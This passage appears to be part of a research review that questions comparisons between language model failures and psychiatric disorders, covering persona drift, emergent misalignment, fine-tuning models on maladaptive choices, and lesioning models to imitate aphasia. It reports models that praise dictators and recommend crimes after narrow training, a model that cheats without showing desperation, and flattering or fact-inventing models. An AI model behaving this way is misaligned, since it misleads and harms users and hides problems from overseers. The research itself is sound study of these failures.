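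The drop often appeared at the earliest point tested and did not keep growing. Unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the drop didn't depend on one particular history. A short reminder of the assistant's role restored the usual manner in nearly every model tested, contrary to what the split-self theory predicts. The change was also too mild to call a collapse. For example, a model might say that it likes Python instead of saying that it has no preferences.

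In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found an internal feature of Gemma 3 4B that behaved somewhat like a switch. It was active in 7.7% of samples with the default assistant and in 91% to 100% of those with an assigned role, but its strength when active was similar in both. A related feature was active in 4.3% of the assistant samples overall, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress. In these cases, the assistant sometimes became theatrical and added stage directions. Suppressing the features restored its ordinary manner.

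In longer emotional conversations, Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. Abrupt and gradual changes can therefore involve similar features, and the speed of a change does not reliably indicate its cause.

### Persona vectors and emergent misalignment

Training can change a model's character more permanently. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, steering directions for traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of a trait to find its vector automatically. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that the further fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector, the more strongly the model displayed that trait. Developers could therefore use the vectors to flag suspicious data before training. Even training on mathematics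 problems with invalid solutions made models more inclined towards evil.

Narrow training can cause broad misalignment, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

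One explanation is that the model infers what sort of author would write insecure code. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the author is malicious, and a malicious author is twice as likely as a benign one to write each insecure program. Ten programs would raise that probability to 91%, and a malicious author would also give bad advice about other things. The same code would be weak evidence of the author's motives if it were written for a security course. The rival explanation is that training alters parts of the network that serve many purposes, so the broad change in behaviour is a side effect.

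Nadaf tested these explanations in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, the model read the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. The differences in its activity gave a small set of directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from its activity throughout training on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model's activity produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

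This is strong evidence that the training used something already in the model, but the intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray a reckless character at all. Another result fits the inference explanation poorly. Nadaf's models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, although the first training step had shown the expected difference. All of this comes from one model.

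Other work supports the idea that the character exists before the narrow training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity before this training to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found in four models that such training strengthened features linked to deception and manipulation and weakened those linked to the assistant's identity. Steering single features induced misalignment in up to 62% of answers, and nearly eliminated it in models that were already misaligned. But training on human-written stories about villains did not reliably induce misalignment, whereas training on question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. The effect therefore seems to depend more on training a model to reply as a villain than on including villains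 in its training text.

The mechanism is still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that different training can produce different kinds of misalignment, which a single evil character would not explain. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. That effect depended largely on the length of the responses, and once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A "lasting" change is therefore one that persists in a new conversation, though more training may still reverse it.

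### Training on maladaptive choices

In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) used narrow training to imitate mental disorders, rather than asking models to act ill. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on 1,000 everyday scenarios for depression or 1,000 for paranoia. Each scenario had two healthy and two maladaptive responses, and the model learned to output only the number of a maladaptive one.

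They then measured the probability the models gave to pathological answers on questionnaires for depression and paranoia, and how much their completions of phrases such as "I feel" had shifted. The results for Qwen include two controls, one trained to choose at random and one trained to choose negative responses unrelated to any diagnosis:

| Training | Depression answers | Paranoia answers | Shift in completions |
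|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Depressive choices | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Random choices | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Negative choices | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

Each model scored high mainly on the questionnaire for its own condition, so the models had learned more than general negativity. Milano and Marocco also argue that learning to act in a depressed or paranoid way gave the models a matching bias in how they interpret events.

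The training data can't establish this, because the responses already contained interpretations. A depressive response to a party invitation was "I won't go. I'll just bring everyone down anyway." In a paranoid one, the speaker claimed that a neighbour was monitoring them. The models may have learned to select gloomy or suspicious interpretations, and the questionnaires then required much the same thing.

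The completions are better evidence because they have a different format. After depressive training, "tired", "sad" and "nothing" became the most likely words after "I feel". But the test used only ten prompts of each type, and negative training produced almost as large a shift as depressive training. Completions of factual sentences also shifted. On a related measure, depressive training changed Llama's completions of factual sentences by 0.50, compared with 0.88 for personal ones.

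A fairer test would train a model on actions alone, such as staying at home, and then ask it why a friend might have cancelled a plan. The experimenter could also vary the evidence, for example by adding that the friend is in hospital. This should still make a model with a paranoid prior less suspicious, but not a model that has only learned to pick the darkest option.

Milano and Marocco also compared their trained models with an untrained Qwen that they told to act paranoid. The untrained model added reminders that it was an AI and advice to seek help, while the trained models did not. They take this as evidence that the trained models were not performing a role. The comparison shows that the trained models did not need an instruction to behave this way, but a model can play a character without saying so. The inference explanation of emergent misalignment would predict the same result if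 the model inferred a depressed or paranoid person instead of a malicious author.

### A disorder or another character

In the role-play view, as Marks and colleagues describe it, the assistant is one of many characters whose words a model can predict. Ko and Geiping cite the writer Nostalgebraist's argument that developers never fully specified this character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. A model that answers a desperate user like a devoted companion in a novel may then be predicting that character correctly.

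The assistant axis fits this view well. Its main features seem to predate post-training, because steering a pretrained model towards the assistant end made it describe itself more often as a professional, such as a therapist or consultant. The strong influence of the user's latest message also makes sense if the model is inferring what kind of scene it is in.

Alternatively, post-training may have turned the assistant into a self-model, which the system uses to predict its own behaviour. Lu and colleagues cite findings that point this way. Some models can distinguish their own writing from other text, and some predict their own answers better than other models can. Models trained to behave in a particular way can also describe that behaviour without seeing examples of it. But Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own traits hardly matched people's ratings of those traits, so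 any self-knowledge is patchy.

Danilov and colleagues provide evidence that the assistant persona has a special status. When Gemma played a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog, many features of the assistant remained active. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every role. These features were mostly absent when Gemma wrote about characters in a story. But the roles involved replying to a user and the stories did not, so some of the shared features may reflect conversation in general rather than the assistant. Having a story character answer a user's emotional message would help to test this.

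The two views make different predictions about a model that has left its character. An experimenter could steer a model until it claims to be a human poet who can't do mathematics, then ask it to forecast which of 100 mathematics problems it will solve. If the forecasts match its real ability, it has kept some knowledge of itself despite claiming to be the poet, much as people with depersonalisation keep insight into their condition. If the forecasts match the poet's supposed ability, the role-play view is more plausible.

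Pretraining rewards a model for continuing any character accurately, while post-training is meant to keep it in one. A model that becomes a user's exclusive companion may therefore be predicting the text correctly even though it has left the character it was trained to keep. This can reasonably be called a malfunction of the assistant, but calling it a disorder in the computational sense requires evidence that the model infers the wrong character from its context or represents itself wrongly, and the experiments on drift provide evidence of neither.

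### Why "dissociation" is a poor name

Persona collapse resembles dissociation in that a familiar character disappears and another takes its place, but dissociation requires something that was previously integrated. *Interpersonal computational modelling of social synchrony in schizophrenia and beyond* quotes the American Psychiatric Association's definition, which describes a disruption in the "normal integration" of consciousness, memory, identity and other functions. Gerrans and colleagues use an account in which the brain stops sensory information from reaching a self-model, which presupposes that a self-model exists.

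Nobody has shown that a language model has a unified self that could split. Lu and colleagues describe the models they studied as only loosely tethered to the assistant character. When such a model starts to speak as a ghost or a criminal, it may simply have switched characters.

The self-model view could make the term "disturbance of the self" more suitable, but its supporters would first have to show that one representation connects a model's identity, its memory of the conversation and its control over its actions, and that these connections fail when the persona collapses. Danilov and colleagues' results suggest that some of the assistant's features persist when the model plays other roles, which is closer to an actor keeping some habits on stage than to a divided self.

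## Where the comparison with mental illness misleads

Like "dissociation", the term "disorder" carries assumptions. Calling any failure of a language model a disorder implies that a mechanism has stopped working properly, that there is a patient, and that psychiatrists understand the human disorder well enough to compare it with something else.

### A standard of proper function

Jerome Wakefield's harmful dysfunction account, from the early 1990s, is an influential attempt to define mental disorder. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* describes the account as classing a condition as a disorder if it harms the person by the standards of their culture and results from an internal mechanism failing to perform its natural function. A natural function is an effect that helps to explain why the mechanism evolved. For example, the heart's natural function is to pump blood, not to make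 a noise, because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

Language models did not evolve, so on a strict reading they have no natural functions and can't have disorders. The best reply is that training is similar to natural selection. It favours weights that predict text well or earn reward, so a mechanism's function could be whatever effect led training to favour it. If an attention head developed because copying names from earlier text improved predictions, then copying names is its function, and damage that stopped it from copying would make it dysfunctional.

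However, this standard often conflicts with what developers and users want. If preference training rewards flattery, a flattering model is doing what its training selected. This may harm users, but no mechanism has failed, so it would not be a disorder on Wakefield's account. The same is true of a model that invents a birthday because its developers' grading rewards guessing.

Developers' own specifications would count both as faults, but a developer can rewrite a specification overnight. A model that refuses medical questions could be working correctly on Monday and faulty on Tuesday with the same weights, which is normal for a product but odd for an illness. Wakefield's account also requires harm to whoever has the condition, while a model's false answers mainly harm its users.

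Psychiatry has no agreed standard of dysfunction that researchers could apply to language models. In *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept*, Lilienfeld and Marino (1995) object to evolutionary definitions of disorder because many mental functions are by-products of evolution, not adaptations. *What is in a name?*, a review of definitions, quotes a rival view that behaviour is dysfunctional if it works against the organism's self-maintenance. An ordinary chatbot does little to maintain itself, so that view would hardly apply to it. Researchers can still call a model's behaviour a fault, as long as they state whose standard it violates.

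### What the patient would be

According to *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mental disorders are conditions attributed to persons. A person has one body and one continuing life, whereas the same model weights can generate thousands of conversations at once, some despairing and others cheerful. If a diagnosis needs a patient, and nothing in a language model fully fits that description, it is unclear what the diagnosis would apply to.

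There are at least three candidates, and they call for different evidence and different repairs:

| Possible patient | Evidence that the fault lies there | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The failure returns in new conversations with nothing to prompt it | Further training |
| The character | The failure comes with one persona and goes with another, on the same weights | New instructions or steering |
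| The conversation | The failure ends when someone deletes the earlier text | Clearing or editing the context |

Gemma's distress spirals fit more than one row of the table, because post-training had made the weights prone to them and the model's own earlier replies did much to sustain them. Psychiatrists similarly distinguish a person's vulnerability to depression from an episode of it, so one could call the weights vulnerable and each spiral an episode.

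This is a reasonable reply, but it makes a model's "vulnerability" depend heavily on its users. Suppose a model spirals in 70% of conversations where the user keeps rejecting its answers and in 0.1% of all others. If 1% of conversations involve repeated rejection, it spirals in 0.8% of conversations overall. If 10% do, it spirals in 7.1%, even though its weights are the same. It is more useful to ask how often the model fails in each kind of conversation than whether it is ill.

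The character a model plays is the strangest candidate for what is disordered. *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?* discusses Wakefield's arguments for separating mental dysfunction from brain dysfunction, and the comparison to software and hardware. A program can fail on a working computer. On the role-play view of personas, the separation goes further in a language model, because the character may be melancholy, as Hamlet is, while the system that writes its lines works properly.

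### Training on descriptions of illness

Pretraining text contains memoirs of depression, clinical case reports and many fictional breakdowns. A model that predicts such text well can produce symptoms, and combine them realistically, whether or not it shares any mechanism with patients, so symptom-like text is weak evidence that it does.

Bayes' rule shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose a model would produce despairing text in a test with a probability of 0.9 if it had the mechanism and 0.8 if it didn't. Seeing the text multiplies the odds that the model has the mechanism by only 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the mechanism was there would raise that estimate to about 11%.

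An experiment on aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage, shows that models can pick up symptoms from text. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, further trained models on 313 transcript samples from people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is effortful and ungrammatical, and 63 from people with Wernicke's aphasia, who speak fluently but make little sense. Before the researchers had damaged any part of the models, a classifier trained on a separate collection of patients' speech could tell the Broca output from the Wernicke output.

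But contamination can't explain everything. The small network that Pipis and colleagues trained on walks through a maze got stuck in loops, although its training data contained no descriptions of perseveration. A model could also learn a process from descriptions of the results, for instance by learning to track a gambler's expected winnings to predict the next bet.

Researchers could test this objection by training two small models on the same text, but with everything about mental illness removed for one of them. If both models' responses become increasingly despairing under repeated rejection, the behaviour doesn't depend on descriptions of mental illness. The filter would have to be very thorough, because ordinary novels often depict despair too.

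### Theories that need a body

Some theories of anxiety and mood describe a loop that runs through the body, such as the one between palpitations and anxiety in a panic attack. A language model has no heartbeat, so this loop can't exist in it.

Another loop might take the bodily loop's place, such as a model reading its own anxious words, but it would be a different mechanism. The remedy would also differ, since slow breathing can interrupt the bodily loop, but interrupting this one would mean deleting the anxious words.

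The same remedy can work on people and on a language model for different reasons, which can make the comparison misleading. Ben-Zion and colleagues lowered GPT-4's anxiety score with relaxation exercises, which work in people partly by slowing the breath and loosening the muscles. GPT-4 has no breath or muscles, so the text must have lowered its score in some other way.

The objection is weaker against theories whose equations don't mention the body. One such theory treats mood as a running average of surprises, which requires only expectations and outcomes, and a model could in principle track both. Learned helplessness is an intermediate case because it assumes that effort has a downside. A chatbot doesn't get tired, but training that penalises long answers might create a substitute for fatigue. The sensible approach is to take each theory separately, remove the parts that depend on something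 the model lacks, and check whether the rest still predicts anything.

### Theories that can fit almost any result

Much of the work on aberrant precision is based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and uses the errors to correct itself. If the theory can accommodate any result in people, then fitting it to a language model shows little.

Precision has an exact mathematical meaning, but in *Unification by Fiat*, Litwin and Miłkowski (2020) show that researchers often equate it with feelings of confidence, trust, salience and attention, usually without saying how the mathematical quantity produces the feeling. They also repeat a concern raised by others that precision can become a "magic modulator", a quantity that researchers adjust until the explanation works.

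The main example is the proposal that people with psychosis have weak perceptual priors and strong higher-level beliefs. In predictive processing, each level communicates only with its neighbours, so a strong belief could affect perception only through the perceptual priors, which under this proposal are too weak to pass it on. Predictions from higher levels are also supposed to suppress activity in sensory areas, but the proposal requires them to increase it.

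The success of circular inference also does not count as a success for predictive processing, because failed inhibition has different effects in the two theories. In the network model behind circular inference, it can make priors either too strong or too weak, depending on which loop is affected. Litwin and Miłkowski argue that in predictive processing it can only weaken them.

Some critics of computational psychiatry are less critical of models of psychosis than of most of the field, because these models make clear predictions and their supporters have called for revisions when the predictions failed. For example, studies have found that, contrary to prediction, people with schizophrenia learn the regularities of visual scenes normally.

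Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) argue in *Testable or bust* that even the more specific versions of predictive processing are flexible enough to explain phenomena that don't exist. The broadest version covers any system that corrects its output in response to errors, which includes gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. In that sense every language model is a predictive processor, including those that never get stuck in loops or express despair, so calling them that doesn't explain why others do.

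Researchers can use the theory's mathematics without accepting the whole theory. Barua and colleagues fitted two weights to some of a model's answers and used them to predict others, and the predictions could have been wrong. Their result would hold even if the theory were wrong about how the brain works.

### How well the measurements repeat

A comparison between a model and patients also requires reliable measurements of the patients. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023), 69 people played a game of choosing between two pictures for money, then played it again five weeks later. Their learning rates in the two sessions correlated at only 0.02 to 0.27, depending on how the researchers estimated them, while their scores on a short personality questionnaire correlated at 0.68 to 0.93.

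The game itself was only part of the problem. When Schaaf and colleagues simulated players whose learning rates never changed, the better estimation methods produced learning rates for losses that correlated at 0.65 to 0.86. The real players had probably changed how they played.

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, ran a larger study with 548 people and five tasks. For the 115 people who returned after two weeks, the average reliability was 0.43, or 0.64 when the researchers analysed both sessions together. But a person's learning rate in one task barely predicted their learning rate in another. Correlations with symptoms were around 0.1, so they accounted for about 1% of the differences between people.

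These participants came from the general public, and differences between patients and healthy people could be larger. Better tasks may also make the measurements more reliable. Schaaf and colleagues cite a study in which people stated their predictions openly and the reliability of their learning rates was 0.74 to 0.82. For now, a claim that a model learns from losses "like a depressed person" compares the model with a measurement that may not describe the same person a month later.

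Language models are easier to measure than people in one respect, because a researcher can run the same weights through the same task a thousand times. But an estimate from one task still may not hold in another. Anyone who estimates a model's learning rate in a slot machine game should check whether it predicts the model's choices in a game with different rules. If it doesn't, the estimate depends on the game as much as on the model.

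### Damaging models on purpose

Aphasia allows a much stricter comparison than most psychiatric conditions. Doctors know that brain damage causes it, researchers can damage a model deliberately, and patients and models can take the same language test.

Wang and colleagues identified the parts of two models that contributed most to learning each type of patient transcript. They then disabled increasing numbers of these parts and gave the models a written version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test scored from 0 to 100, on which a score below 93.8 indicates aphasia. Because enough damage of any kind will lower a score, they also tested the models with the same number of parts disabled at random. Disabling the chosen parts produced a more systematic, aphasia-like decline than disabling random ones.

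But a low total score doesn't show that a model fails in the same way as a patient. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, therefore compared individual symptoms. In five models with about a billion parameters each, they zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer. They compared the resulting 112,426 responses with 6,000 texts from a research archive, 5,000 from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both sets for the same symptoms.

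| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The models always chose the most likely token, which encourages loops, so the row on loops exaggerates the difference. Choosing tokens this way can't explain the near absence of word-finding trouble.

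The symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In a smaller set of texts that speech and language specialists had annotated, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts matched a classical aphasia syndrome, compared with none of the 255 model texts.

Roll and colleagues found some resemblance, since certain kinds of damage produced symptoms closer to one human syndrome than to another. But they conclude that the human syndromes depend on how the brain learns and processes language, and don't arise in every damaged language system. Their method still showed that damage to a model's attention mostly affected fluency and word forms, while damage to its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, led to vague or formulaic text that wandered off the subject.

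Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared a model's errors with the location of brain damage. Using data from 214 stroke patients who had named pictures and 184 who had completed sentences, they built equations that predict damage in 24 brain regions from the kinds of errors a patient makes. They then added random noise to single layers of a 13-billion-parameter model, gave it the same tests and entered its errors into the equations as if they were a patient's.

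For each version of the damaged model, the researchers compared the predicted brain damage with the real damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. The match was better than with five random patients in 67.1% of 1,987 versions for picture naming and 68.3% of 2,228 versions for sentence completion. Chance would give about 50% in both cases. The average improvement in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

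This shows that the model's errors can resemble patients' errors, but the link to the brain is less impressive than it looks. The equations and the lesions used to check them both come from patients, so any set of errors that resembled a patient's might pass the check, even one a researcher made up. Running made-up errors through the same procedure would show how much the language model contributes.

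Fridriksson and colleagues, some of whom have a financial interest in patents on the method, leave open whether the model and the brain share any internal organisation. They also report that errors of sound, such as "sheeb" for "sheep", were much rarer in the model than in patients, probably because the model builds text from tokens rather than speech sounds.

These experiments can reveal that expected symptoms are missing, whereas picking out a transcript because it sounds depressed can reveal only similarities. To study distress spirals in the same way, researchers could mix Gemma's replies with messages written by people with depression and have clinicians score them all for a full list of symptoms without knowing which were which. If Gemma showed self-criticism but few of the other symptoms that usually accompany it in people, "depression" would be the wrong name.

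### The cost of the wrong comparison

A psychiatric name can lead developers to the wrong remedy. Therapy works by talking to the patient, and the obvious equivalent is adding calming or corrective text to the context. That may help in one conversation, but it doesn't change the weights for the next user. For example, reassurance only partly reduced Gemma's spirals, whereas preference training nearly eliminated them. Similarly, if a model invents facts because developers reward guessing, teaching it to question its perceptions would not remove the cause.

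The name also affects how people treat a model. A user might spend an evening comforting a chatbot when a new conversation would have restored its usual behaviour. Another might read that a chatbot is "psychotic" and fear that it could do anything, when it had only continued a strange prompt. Developers could make the opposite mistake and relax because a model sounds calm, although Claude could cheat with no sign of desperation in its reasoning. The objections in this section show that resemblance to a disorder is poor evidence for or against models having feelings.

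The comparison may also harm patients. *Mental Disorder (Illness)* notes that psychiatric manuals regularly rename conditions, often solely to reduce stigma. Using "schizophrenic" to mean that a chatbot writes nonsense works against that effort. Researchers could measure any harm by giving people the same news story about a faulty chatbot, with or without the diagnosis, and then asking how willing they would be to work with someone who has the condition.

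Even careful use of a clinical term can mislead the public about an illness. Roll and colleagues warn that readers may mistake "aphasia" in a model for a medical or cognitive state. Someone who first met the word in a story about damaged chatbots might also expect patients to repeat themselves endlessly and lose track of the subject, even though people with Broca's aphasia often understand much of what others say.
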